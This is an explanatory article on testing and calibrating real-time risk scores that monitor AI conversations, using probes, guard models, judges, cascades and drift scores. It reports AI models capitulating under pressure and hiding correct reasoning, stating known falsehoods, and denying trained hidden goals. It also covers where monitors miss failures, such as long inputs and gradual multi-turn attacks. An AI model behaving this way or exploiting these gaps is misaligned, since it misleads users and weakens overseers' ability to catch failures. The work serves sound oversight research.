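# Calibrating real-time risk scores for monitoring AI conversations

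## What a risk score claims and how the claim can be tested

A real-time risk score is an automated monitor's numerical estimate of how likely a specific failure is in an ongoing conversation between a person and an AI model. The monitor reads the conversation and updates the score after every turn, which consists of one user message and the model's reply. The failures covered here are the model giving up a correct answer because the user keeps pushing, deceiving the user, or manipulating the user. An operator sets a threshold, and a score above it raises an alert, which might hold back the reply or send the transcript to a human reviewer. Medicine uses similar scores, such as a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, and much of the vocabulary for testing risk scores comes from there.

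A risk score of 0.30 implies that the turn is riskier than any turn with a lower score and that about three in ten turns with this score go wrong. Either claim can be true without the other, and testing them requires a written definition of what counts as going wrong.

### One conversation, scored turn by turn

In this invented example, a user asks whether water boils at a higher or lower temperature on a high mountain. It boils at a lower temperature because the air pressure is lower, but the user believes the opposite. The operator has set the threshold at 0.50.

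| Turn | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the question; the model answers correctly. | 0.02 |
| 2 | The user doubts the answer; the model repeats it. | 0.04 |
| 3 | The user recalls that pasta took longer to cook in the Alps; the model explains that cooler water cooks more slowly. | 0.06 |
| 4 | The user cites a physics teacher; the model holds its position. | 0.11 |
| 5 | The user complains of condescension; the model apologises for its tone and keeps its answer. | 0.24 |
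| 6 | The user says that everyone at the table disagrees with the model; the model grants that the matter is confusing, then restates the answer. | 0.42 |
| 7 | The user says the exchange is humiliating; the model calls the user's reasoning sensible and leaves the correct answer out. | 0.63 (alert) |
| 8 | The user asks why cookbooks give longer times; the model returns to the correct explanation. | 0.38 |
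| 9 | The user demands a plain yes; the model states that water boils at a higher temperature on mountains. | 0.91 (failure) |
| 10 | The user asks for cooking advice; the model gives advice that rests on the false claim. | 0.88 |

The first alert comes at turn 7 and the failure at turn 9, so the lead time is two turns. At turn 8, the model recovers and the score drops. If the user had given up then, the alert would have counted as a false alarm, even though turn 7 would have been the same. One could also argue that the model had already failed at turn 7, when its reply no longer contained the right answer.

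### Capitulation and justified changes of mind

Capitulation means that the model drops a correct or justified position under pressure, without new evidence or argument. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this definition into a labelling procedure. One language model plays a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and another, the judge, rates each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (collapse). A reply counts as collapse only if the monitored model asserts the false claim in its own voice as a general truth. An apology, silence about the right answer, or a concession for the sake of argument does not qualify. By this rule, turn 7 scores 1 and the failure occurs at turn 9.

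*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, applies a looser rule, which requires the answer under pressure to move away from the truth and towards the user's wrong belief. A labeller following that rule could place the failure at turn 7, which would cut the lead time from two turns to none without changing any score.

The label also depends on the model's first answer, since a model that starts out wrong has no correct answer to abandon. Tang and colleagues flag such cases as "turn-1 ignorance". On 100 questions with a false premise, they found 2 to 8 such cases for each of four commercial models and 37 to 52 for each of three small open ones. They include these cases in their headline collapse rates, so those rates partly measure ignorance. Counting every changed answer similarly mixes reversals from correct to incorrect with other changes. In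 *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 15–34% of cases when the user asserted something false, while the rate of reversals from a correct judgement to an incorrect one was 13–27.5%. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers.

A model that changes its answer may be right to do so. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a right answer for a wrong one after the user merely asserts disagreement, from rational updating, in which it replaces a wrong answer with the right one after the user supplies relevant information. The four open models in the study yielded to pressure in 17% to 74% of the cases where they had been right, and corrected themselves in 54% to 64% of the cases where they had been wrong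 and received a reference note. A monitor that reacts to every reversal would raise alerts on both behaviours. The study also found that the internal components driving the two overlap substantially, so a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, may also have trouble telling them apart.

Real users mix pressure with evidence, and they often present the evidence as their own opinion. When Ma and colleagues introduced the same note with "I think", models corrected themselves less often, by 7 to 15 percentage points. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests this mixture and names the opposite failure, stubbornness, in which a model keeps its old answer against the supplied context. Its contexts are deliberately counterfactual, so a model passes by adopting a false answer. This makes it a reasonable test of whether a model follows a document,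 but a poor source of labels for whether a model should have changed its answer.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) calls a model sycophantic if pressure changes its answers or if evidence fails to. This definition works poorly for a monitor because the two failures need opposite remedies, more firmness for yielding and less for stubbornness. An alert that could mean either gives the reviewer little to act on.

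### Deception and honest error

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A false statement alone does not meet this definition, because the model may be mistaken or hallucinating. The label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and a transcript shows neither directly.

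The researchers describe three ways a labeller can mistake other behaviour for dishonesty. The behaviour may be a reflex, as with a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model may be role-playing. One benchmark casts it as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President, and counts a denial as dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a short story, describing its own posture and racing pulse, which suggests that it treated the prompt as fiction. Or the prompt may have changed the model's beliefs. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it held to that identity so firmly that they thought the behaviour was better described as a changed belief than as a lie.

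A more modest target is the known falsehood, a statement that contradicts what the model believes. Examples are easier to produce because the labeller has to establish only what the model believes, not what it intends. The model's written reasoning can help where it is available. In one run that Tang and colleagues report, a model conceded at turn 12 that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In its reasoning, it called the agreement a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Across the four models with readable reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. Some capitulations are therefore probably also known falsehoods, so a labelling scheme has to allow a turn to carry both labels. As Smith and colleagues point out, if labellers rely on written reasoning alone, they will mark deception as honest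 whenever the model doesn't spell it out.

### Manipulation and persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine, from manipulation, which circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason. It lists eight manipulative cues that can be counted, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It also separates process, meaning whether the model used such a cue, from outcome, meaning whether the person's belief or behaviour changed.

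The distinction matters for scoring because a score that predicts cues well may be poor at predicting changes in belief or behaviour. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the researchers had instructed the model to use them, compared with 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. However, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or behaviour.

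Even the cues are hard to label. The judge model that Akbulut and colleagues used matched human labels on 94.8% of clear examples and 57.3% of a challenge set full of borderline ones. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement with lay raters was −0.046. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge captured something more stable than lay opinion, but a simpler reading is that there was little agreement among any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the line between manipulation and legitimate influence as contested.

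Labels for capitulation are much more reliable. A human annotator agreed with the SPINE judge on 88% of 100 turns (κ = 0.76, where κ is agreement corrected for chance). But half of those turns were collapses by design, so the figure does not apply to ordinary traffic, where wrongly flagged turns could outnumber real failures even if the judge rarely flags a turn wrongly.

### Failing now or failing soon

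A risk score can indicate whether the failure is happening in the current turn (detection) or will happen later (forecasting). *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes conversational forecasting as predicting whether an ongoing conversation will lead to some specified event. The best-developed case is predicting whether an online argument between people will end in a personal attack. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) describe this kind of forecaster in *Wait! There's a Way Out*. After each comment, it gives the probability of an attack, which may come in the next comment, much later or never.

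The correct labels for the boiling-water conversation depend on whether the score is meant to detect failure or forecast it. For detection, turn 9 is the failing turn, and the labelling rules must specify whether turn 10 is a second failure or a continuation of the first. For a forecast of failure within the next three turns, the positive cases are turns 6, 7 and 8. The alert at turn 7 is therefore a useful warning if the score is a forecast, but a false alarm if it is meant to detect failure. An operator can learn very little from a score of 0.63 without knowing which event it refers to and over how many turns.

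It is easy to confuse detecting existing trouble with forecasting later trouble. Kim and colleagues note that datasets of derailing threads have labels only for whole conversations, so developers train their models on the text just before the final comment. This biases the models towards detecting tension that is already there. Monitors of AI models may have a similar problem. In SPINE, drops in the strength of a model's position did not reliably predict a later collapse, so a system could be excellent at spotting a weakening reply and still forecast badly.

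### What an alert can get right and wrong

Once the event is defined, each case falls into one of four groups. An alert with a failure is a true positive, and an alert without one is a false positive, or false alarm. A failure without an alert is a false negative, or miss. A case with neither is a true negative. Kim and colleagues also consider timing, counting an alert as a true positive only if it comes before the attack. They count a conversation that stays civil as a false positive if it triggers even one alert. An alert in the same turn as the failure would be a success for a detector but a miss for a forecaster.

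Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a failure:

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failing cases that raise an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-failing cases that raise one, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. A developer can therefore truthfully report 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate even though most alerts are wrong. Precision also falls as failures become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. All three figures apply to a single alert threshold, and lowering it would catch more failures but raise more false alarms.

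### Good ranking and true probabilities

Discrimination is how well a score ranks failing cases above the others. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have or develop the condition. One conversation cannot show whether 0.63 was the right score at turn 7, so testing it requires collecting many turns with scores near 0.63 and counting how many failed.

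Two invented scorers show how far the properties can separate. Both rate the same ten conversations, two of which fail.

| | The two that failed | The eight that did not | Average score | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Scorer B | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 in every case | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Scorer A ranks the conversations perfectly, and a threshold of 0.92 would separate the failures from the rest without a mistake. But its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, an error that measures such as the Brier score detect. An operator who treated them as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.50 would get ten alerts for two failures. Scorer B gives every conversation the same score, the base rate, which is the share of conversations that fail. It is calibrated because it predicts that two in ten will fail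 and two in ten do, but no threshold can pick out the conversations that need attention.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failing one, with ties counting as half. Scorer A has an AUROC of 1 and scorer B has 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged.

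Deployed models with similar AUROCs can also differ in calibration. The 2019 paper on calibration compares two British models of heart-disease risk with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, 110 of every 1,000 men qualified for treatment under the well-calibrated model, compared with 206 under the other, which overestimated risk despite its slightly higher AUROC.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found poor calibration in guard models, which are language models that screen prompts and replies for unsafe content. On prompts written to get past safety training, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, of 92.8%, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 34.9 percentage points.

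## How a score is computed at each turn and how well it detects a present failure

A monitor can compute its score from the conversation, from the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, or from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Four kinds of scorer use these inputs. Probes classify the activations. Guard models label text as safe or unsafe. Judges are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. Drift scores track the probabilities that the monitored model gives to a chosen set of words. Researchers have mostly tested how well these scores rank cases, or how many errors they make at one threshold, and neither test measures calibration.

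### Probes

At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results. If xⱼ stands for the activations at token j in one chosen layer, w for the weights and b for a constant, the token's score is

sⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

The developer runs the model over labelled conversations and adjusts w and b until the failing ones score high and the others low. A turn has many tokens, so the probe has to pool their scores. The simplest way is to take their mean, s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), then turns the pooled score into a number between 0 and 1.

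That range makes the output look like a probability, but its level depends on how common failures were in the training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on a set of transcripts, exactly half of which contained a falsehood. In traffic where falsehoods are much rarer, the probes' scores would tend to overstate the risk.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations while writing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put the computation at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model monitor needs. However, a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks, and it needs newly fitted weights for each new model.

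The mean works badly on long texts. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and harmless tokens score −1. In one version, a single stray token scores 5. In the other, ten tokens in a row score 5 because the text contains a short harmful passage.

| Pooling rule | One stray token | Ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.99 | −0.94 |
| Highest single token | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Highest moving average | 2.00 | 4.99 |
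| Highest ten-token window | −0.40 | 5.00 |

The harmful passage barely raises the mean, and the highest single-token score cannot distinguish the passage from noise. The moving average updates after every token by the rule mⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁, here with α = 0.5, and the monitor keeps its highest value. One stray token is enough to push that value well above zero. The ten-token window separates the harmful passage from noise most clearly, although it could miss a harmful passage of only two or three tokens.

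Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem at Google DeepMind when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes detect something the user does, so the results aren't direct evidence about capitulation or deception by the model, but the difficulty with length should still apply. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar input, including harmful requests placed among large amounts of harmless code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

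| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

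The moving average fixed the misses on long inputs but produced far too many false alarms. For further work, the researchers selected a probe that takes the highest average over windows of ten tokens, with learned weights determining how much each token counts. It handled long inputs even though it was trained only on short ones. Training an earlier design directly on long prompts gave a similar overall error but required 22 times the computing resources.

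The multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become harmful over several turns, so they are the study's closest match to slow capitulation. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, although its training data included multi-turn attacks. All these figures are error rates at one threshold, so they measure discrimination, not calibration. They are fairly realistic because the researchers chose the threshold on separate data from a different mix of sources.

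If a rule keeps the highest value from the whole conversation so far, the score can never fall. In the boiling-water conversation, it would have stayed at 0.63 or above from turn 7 onwards, even though the model recovered at turn 8. To show whether the model is failing now, a monitor has to start afresh at each turn.

### Cascades

Language models usually handle unfamiliar inputs better than probes do, but running a comparably capable one over every conversation could double the cost of a service. A cascade uses two thresholds to run the language model only when the probe is uncertain. The system does nothing if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, raises an alert if it is above the upper one, and sends the conversation to the language model if it is in between. If a probe had produced the scores in the boiling-water conversation, and the thresholds were 0.20 and 0.80, turns 1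 to 4 would pass, turns 5 to 8 would go to the language model, and turns 9 and 10 would raise alerts immediately.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade which sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Sending more cases to Flash eventually raised the error, presumably because the probe was the better classifier on the cases where it was confident. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a different weighting could favour sending a different share of cases to Flash.

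A cascade cannot detect a failure that the probe scores below the lower threshold, because it does not send that turn to the language model. It also gives the operator a probe score for most turns and a language model's verdict for the rest. These are on different scales, so each needs its own calibration test.

Developers already use longer cascades. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one for the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, passes cases to a model-based reviewer and then to an investigative agent, and ends with an automated investigation and a human response.

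### Guard models

A guard model receives a message, often with the conversation before it, and writes a short label. Like any language model, it first assigns a probability to every token it might write, and a monitor can use the probability of "unsafe" as its score. If the guard model gives 0.60 to "unsafe", 0.20 to "safe" and 0.20 to everything else, the score is 0.60, or 0.75 (0.60/0.80) if the developer counts only the two labels. Both conventions are reasonable, but at most one of the two scores can be the true probability that the text is unsafe.

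The score measures how likely the guard model is to write a certain word. Training the model to choose the right label more often doesn't guarantee that this likelihood matches how often the text is unsafe, and Liu and colleagues measured how far apart the two can be. Another weakness is that developers train guard models to detect violations of a content policy, such as hate speech or instructions for violence. A false statement about boiling water violates no such policy, so an off-the-shelf guard model would probably give turn 9 a low score. To detect capitulation, an operator would have to retrain the model on labelled capitulations.

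### Judges

A judge is easier to adapt because the operator only has to write down what counts as a failure. The judge then reads the conversation and returns a rating. It can also give a reviewer more than a single number. The judge that Tang and colleagues used for SPINE rates collapse and firmness and records whether each reply restates the correction.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' text monitors instead gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. A judge writes such a rating as text, and nothing in the procedure makes a rating of 70 correspond to 70 failures in 100 cases. Some operators ask the same judge several times and count the votes, but the share of positive votes measures only the judge's consistency. The votes can all agree and still be wrong if the judge misapplies the definition in the same way each time.

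In the FIBS tests, three commercial judges did worse than the best open-weight judges because the services hosting them blocked some requests. A judge can also miss errors that it shares with the monitored model. For example, if both models repeat the same government's line on a sensitive question, the judge is unlikely to flag the answer as false.

Some judges also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. Anthropic worries that this reasoning will become less informative, because its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

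One response is to translate the activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must carry information about the original activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong.

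Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors that read activations in production but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Drift in the model's word probabilities

A drift score uses the words the monitored model might have written as well as those it did write. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, developed one called GAUGE to detect conversations in which a chatbot deepens a child's distress without openly toxic language. Before each token of the reply, GAUGE records the probability the model assigns to each word in a fixed lexicon of emotion words. It then averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the reply, producing a list z with one number for each lexicon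 word.

GAUGE compares z with a second list, λ, representing the typical pattern of a harmful reply. To build λ, the researchers took labelled dialogues one at a time and moved λ towards the pattern of each harmful dialogue and away from that of each safe one. The main score is the cosine similarity cos(λ, z), which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when z points in the same direction as λ. A second score measures how far the words' probabilities lie above their usual levels.

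Park and colleagues call fitting λ "calibration", but it only sets the weights. A cosine of 0.3 does not correspond to any stated frequency of harm. Despite its name, the main score, Negative Risk Shift, describes one reply at a time, so an operator who wants to see drift across a conversation has to compare the scores of successive turns.

On a test set of dialogues with context-dependent harms, GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the guard model Llama Guard 3. When a harmful dialogue was paired with a safe one, GAUGE therefore gave the safe one the higher risk score about a third of the time. GAUGE's F1 score was 0.64, but HateBERT, an older classifier, scored 0.63 with an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. AUROC is the more informative comparison because a monitor can reach that F1 by flagging every dialogue if nearly half of them are harmful.

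In a second test, 6% of harmful prompts designed around child safety got past GAUGE, compared with 97% for Llama Guard 3. Because this measure counts only harmful prompts, a monitor could get a perfect score of 0% by blocking every question a child asked.

GAUGE adds 2–3% to the running time, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. Its main weakness is that sympathetic replies contain many of the same words as harmful ones. "I understand why you feel hopeless" can score as high-risk whether the chatbot is offering comfort or encouraging despair. The lexicon also leaves out emojis and much of the slang that teenagers use.

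The model's confidence in its own answer is a simpler score from the same source. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer and compared it with linear probes, using trivia questions and seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probes did in all but the two smallest models, but the probes could produce a score before the model had written anything. These models are small by current standards, and the study tested only ordinary errors. A model that deliberately states a falsehood may do so with high confidence.

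### Detecting deception

Most of the best detection results concern known falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. In a typical example, the assistant gives a wrong answer on purpose, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant replies "Yes". The transcript shows that the reply is false, so the same label works for any model that reads it. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

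To score a new reply, the researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe on two prepared answers, "Yes" and "No". The score is the difference between the two results. Subtracting cancels whatever the topic or setting adds to both, but the score is then no longer a probability, even nominally.

The researchers first tested the probes on AI agents doing routine computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to do something the user had not requested, and the monitor had to flag every step from the first unauthorised one onwards. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each of three large models flagged more of these steps than the open-weight model Kimi K3 did as a judge. The gap was widest for Qwen3.5-397B, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

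The AUROCs were much closer together. Across the two test environments, the best probes reached 0.987 and 0.980, and the strongest text monitors reached 0.977 and 0.976. AUROC averages over every false-positive rate, including rates that would produce more alerts than reviewers could handle, so two monitors with nearly equal AUROCs can differ greatly at the strict thresholds operators need.

The comparison favoured the probes in some respects. The judges saw neither the agents' reasoning nor their system prompts, so the result does not show that probes beat a judge with access to both. The researchers set each monitor's threshold using the harmless steps of the test, whereas a real operator has to choose it before the traffic arrives. In the environment with longer tasks, they asked the agent specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms. Asking such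 a specific question requires knowing in advance what kind of failure to look for.

On most of the larger models, all four probe designs came within 0.05 AUROC of one another, although their sizes differ greatly. For Qwen3.5-397B, the simplest has about 25,000 weights and the largest about 7 million. Kimi K3 was the exception. On that model, the linear design scored 0.89, while the two designs that combine information across many tokens and layers scored 0.98. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

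The tests of pressured answers are closer to ordinary conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions and kept only the ones it answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and counted the reply as a known falsehood if the model followed the hint. For most models, the best probes separated these replies from the honest ones almost perfectly. The results were weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token.

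A much simpler score did about as well on many of these models. It is computed by asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, then comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". Both methods had an easier task than a deployed monitor would, because the test included only questions on which the model was not unsure to begin with. A model under pressure from a real user will often have started out unsure.

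To test detection of politically motivated falsehoods, the researchers used 90 questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. A judge labeled each answer by rating it from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. Real conversations also contain half-truths and evasions that fall between those ratings, and the AUROC on those could be considerably lower.

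A probe can also help distinguish false denials from true ones that can look identical to a reader of the transcript. The researchers tested eight versions of one model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, by asking about goals that the model had and goals that it lacked. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five versions, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three.

One of the eight models had learned to recommend a particular company to business customers but not to users on the free tier. The probe flagged its denials to business customers but almost none of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model did not believe it had the goal while it was serving free users. A low score therefore applies only to the role the model is playing at that moment, and the same model could deceive in another role. All the FIBS results are evidence of discrimination,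 but they do not measure how often a reply with a given score is false.

### Detecting capitulation

The pressured multiple-choice answers already resemble capitulation, and other studies have trained probes to detect it directly. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits a linear probe to each layer and each attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) to find where a switch from a correct to an incorrect answer is easiest to detect. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) instead predicts how strongly the model favours the correct answer. At the end of each sentence of the model's reasoning, a probe estimates the logarithm of P(correct) / P(distractor), where the distractor is the wrong answer that the user suggested. At zero the two answers are equally likely, and each fall of about 0.7 halves the odds in favour of the correct one.

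This estimate is closer to a usable probability than most scores are, because it refers to a defined quantity that researchers can measure. However, it is the probability that the model will choose an answer, which is different from how often capitulation occurs in real traffic. In one 8-billion-parameter model, probes beat text-only classifiers by 15 percentage points, so the activations held information that the wording did not. In a model from the Falcon family, the signal may have been mostly in the wording, in which case a text classifier would work at least as well.

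A judge that reads the reasoning faces a different problem, because a model's reasoning can stay correct while its answer becomes wrong under pressure, as happened in many of the SPINE collapses. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, measured how often this happens. They asked a question and then pushed back eight times, with doubt, emotional appeals, claims of expertise and suggestions of wrong answers. In one case, after a single "Are you sure?", the model worked out again where tonsillar tissue is found, chose the right option in its reasoning and then gave a different one as its answer.

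The main measurements come from Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Li and colleagues took the first turn in which the model abandoned a correct answer and checked whether its reasoning for that turn still ended on the correct answer.

| Questions | Reasoning | Questions on which the answer flipped | Reasoning still correct at first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
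| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| Academic subjects | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| Academic subjects | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| School mathematics | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

Reasoning made the model less likely to give way, and when it did, the reasoning was still right about half the time on the general and academic questions. There were few such cases, and the 95% interval for the academic questions runs from 35% to 65%. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its reasoning in a separate channel, had a similar rate on those questions, 53%. The rate was 19–22% for Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers prompted to reason within its reply. The labels depend on a language model that extracted the conclusion from each piece of reasoning. When GPT-4o repeated the extraction on the cases with correct reasoning and a wrong answer, it agreed on 86%, found no clear conclusion in 13% and disagreed on 1%.

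A judge that read only the reasoning would therefore have passed about half of these capitulations as sound. A judge that reads only the reply can catch them if it has the right answer or the model's earlier one. A monitor can also compare the reasoning with the reply and raise the score when they end on different answers. This requires no answer key, which is an advantage in open conversation. But it can catch only those capitulations in which the reasoning still reaches the right answer, and it would also flag the occasional turn in which the reasoning ends on a wrong answer but the reply is right.

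This kind of alert is better used to prompt a review than to trigger an automatic correction. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning, the rewrites introduced more errors than they fixed on both sets of multiple-choice questions. When the user presses for a wrong option, the reasoning also contains that option, which can carry over into the rewrite.

The same study suggests caution with scores based on output probabilities. In 84% of the cases where the reasoning was right and the answer wrong, the correct letter was the most likely next token immediately after the reasoning ended, and its average probability was 0.82. A score that tracked the model's confidence in the correct answer at that point would have indicated low risk just before the model capitulated. These results describe how capitulation happens, but nobody has yet turned the mismatch between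 reasoning and answer into a score and tested its discrimination or calibration on ordinary conversations.

### Detecting manipulation and harmful attachment

There is less evidence on manipulation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a judge on a related problem, the one-sided emotional attachment a user can form to a chatbot. The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations, of which ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a sycophantic chatbot without such a relationship, and ten showed neither. After every message from either side, another Claude model read the conversation so far and decided five times whether it was parasocial.

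| Votes needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Sycophantic conversations blocked | Other conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect result under the unanimity rule is weak evidence because the sample is small. With 10 successes out of 10, the true recall could be as low as 74%, and with no false alarms in 20 conversations, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14% (each at 95% confidence). The same family of models wrote and judged the conversations, so the judge may have detected Claude's typical portrayal of a parasocial conversation, whereas real ones are probably messier and develop more slowly.

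Under the looser rules, sycophancy alone was enough to win a majority of the votes in six of ten conversations, so the score partly measured how agreeable the chatbot was. Of the 16 conversations that reached at least three votes at some point, ten (63%) were parasocial. This is the closest the study comes to a calibration check, and the figure applies only to a collection in which the researchers had made a third of the conversations parasocial. The method also uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot, so it would be hard to run on every turn unless a scorer that uses fewer tokens screened the turns first.

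Under the unanimity rule, four of the ten detections came on a message from the user. One came on the first message, before the chatbot had replied, when the user wrote, "You're the only source I trust now." That detection is a useful warning about the user's state of mind, but an operator scoring manipulation by the model would have to count it as a false alarm.

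## How well scores forecast a failure some turns ahead

A forecast gives the operator time to act before the model fails. The amount of time depends on when failures happen and how early the conversation shows signs of them.

### When failures occur

No monitor can give advance warning of a failure in the first reply, but most sycophancy appears in later replies. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios, each a five-turn conversation with a simulated user who adapts to the model's replies. The models failed in 26% to 64% of the scenarios. For each failure, a judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly, and the researchers recorded which reply the sentence came from.

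| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sycophancy failures | 6% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 31% |

Only 1% of the most severe failures were in the first reply. Some failures began earlier than the table shows, because the sentence that shows a failure most clearly is not always the first sign of it.

In the longer SPINE conversations, many models that hold out for five turns give in later. The table shows the share of runs that had collapsed by each turn when the user held a false factual belief.

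| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The same models resisted better when the user pressed a stereotype, with collapse rates of 20% to 62% by turn 25.

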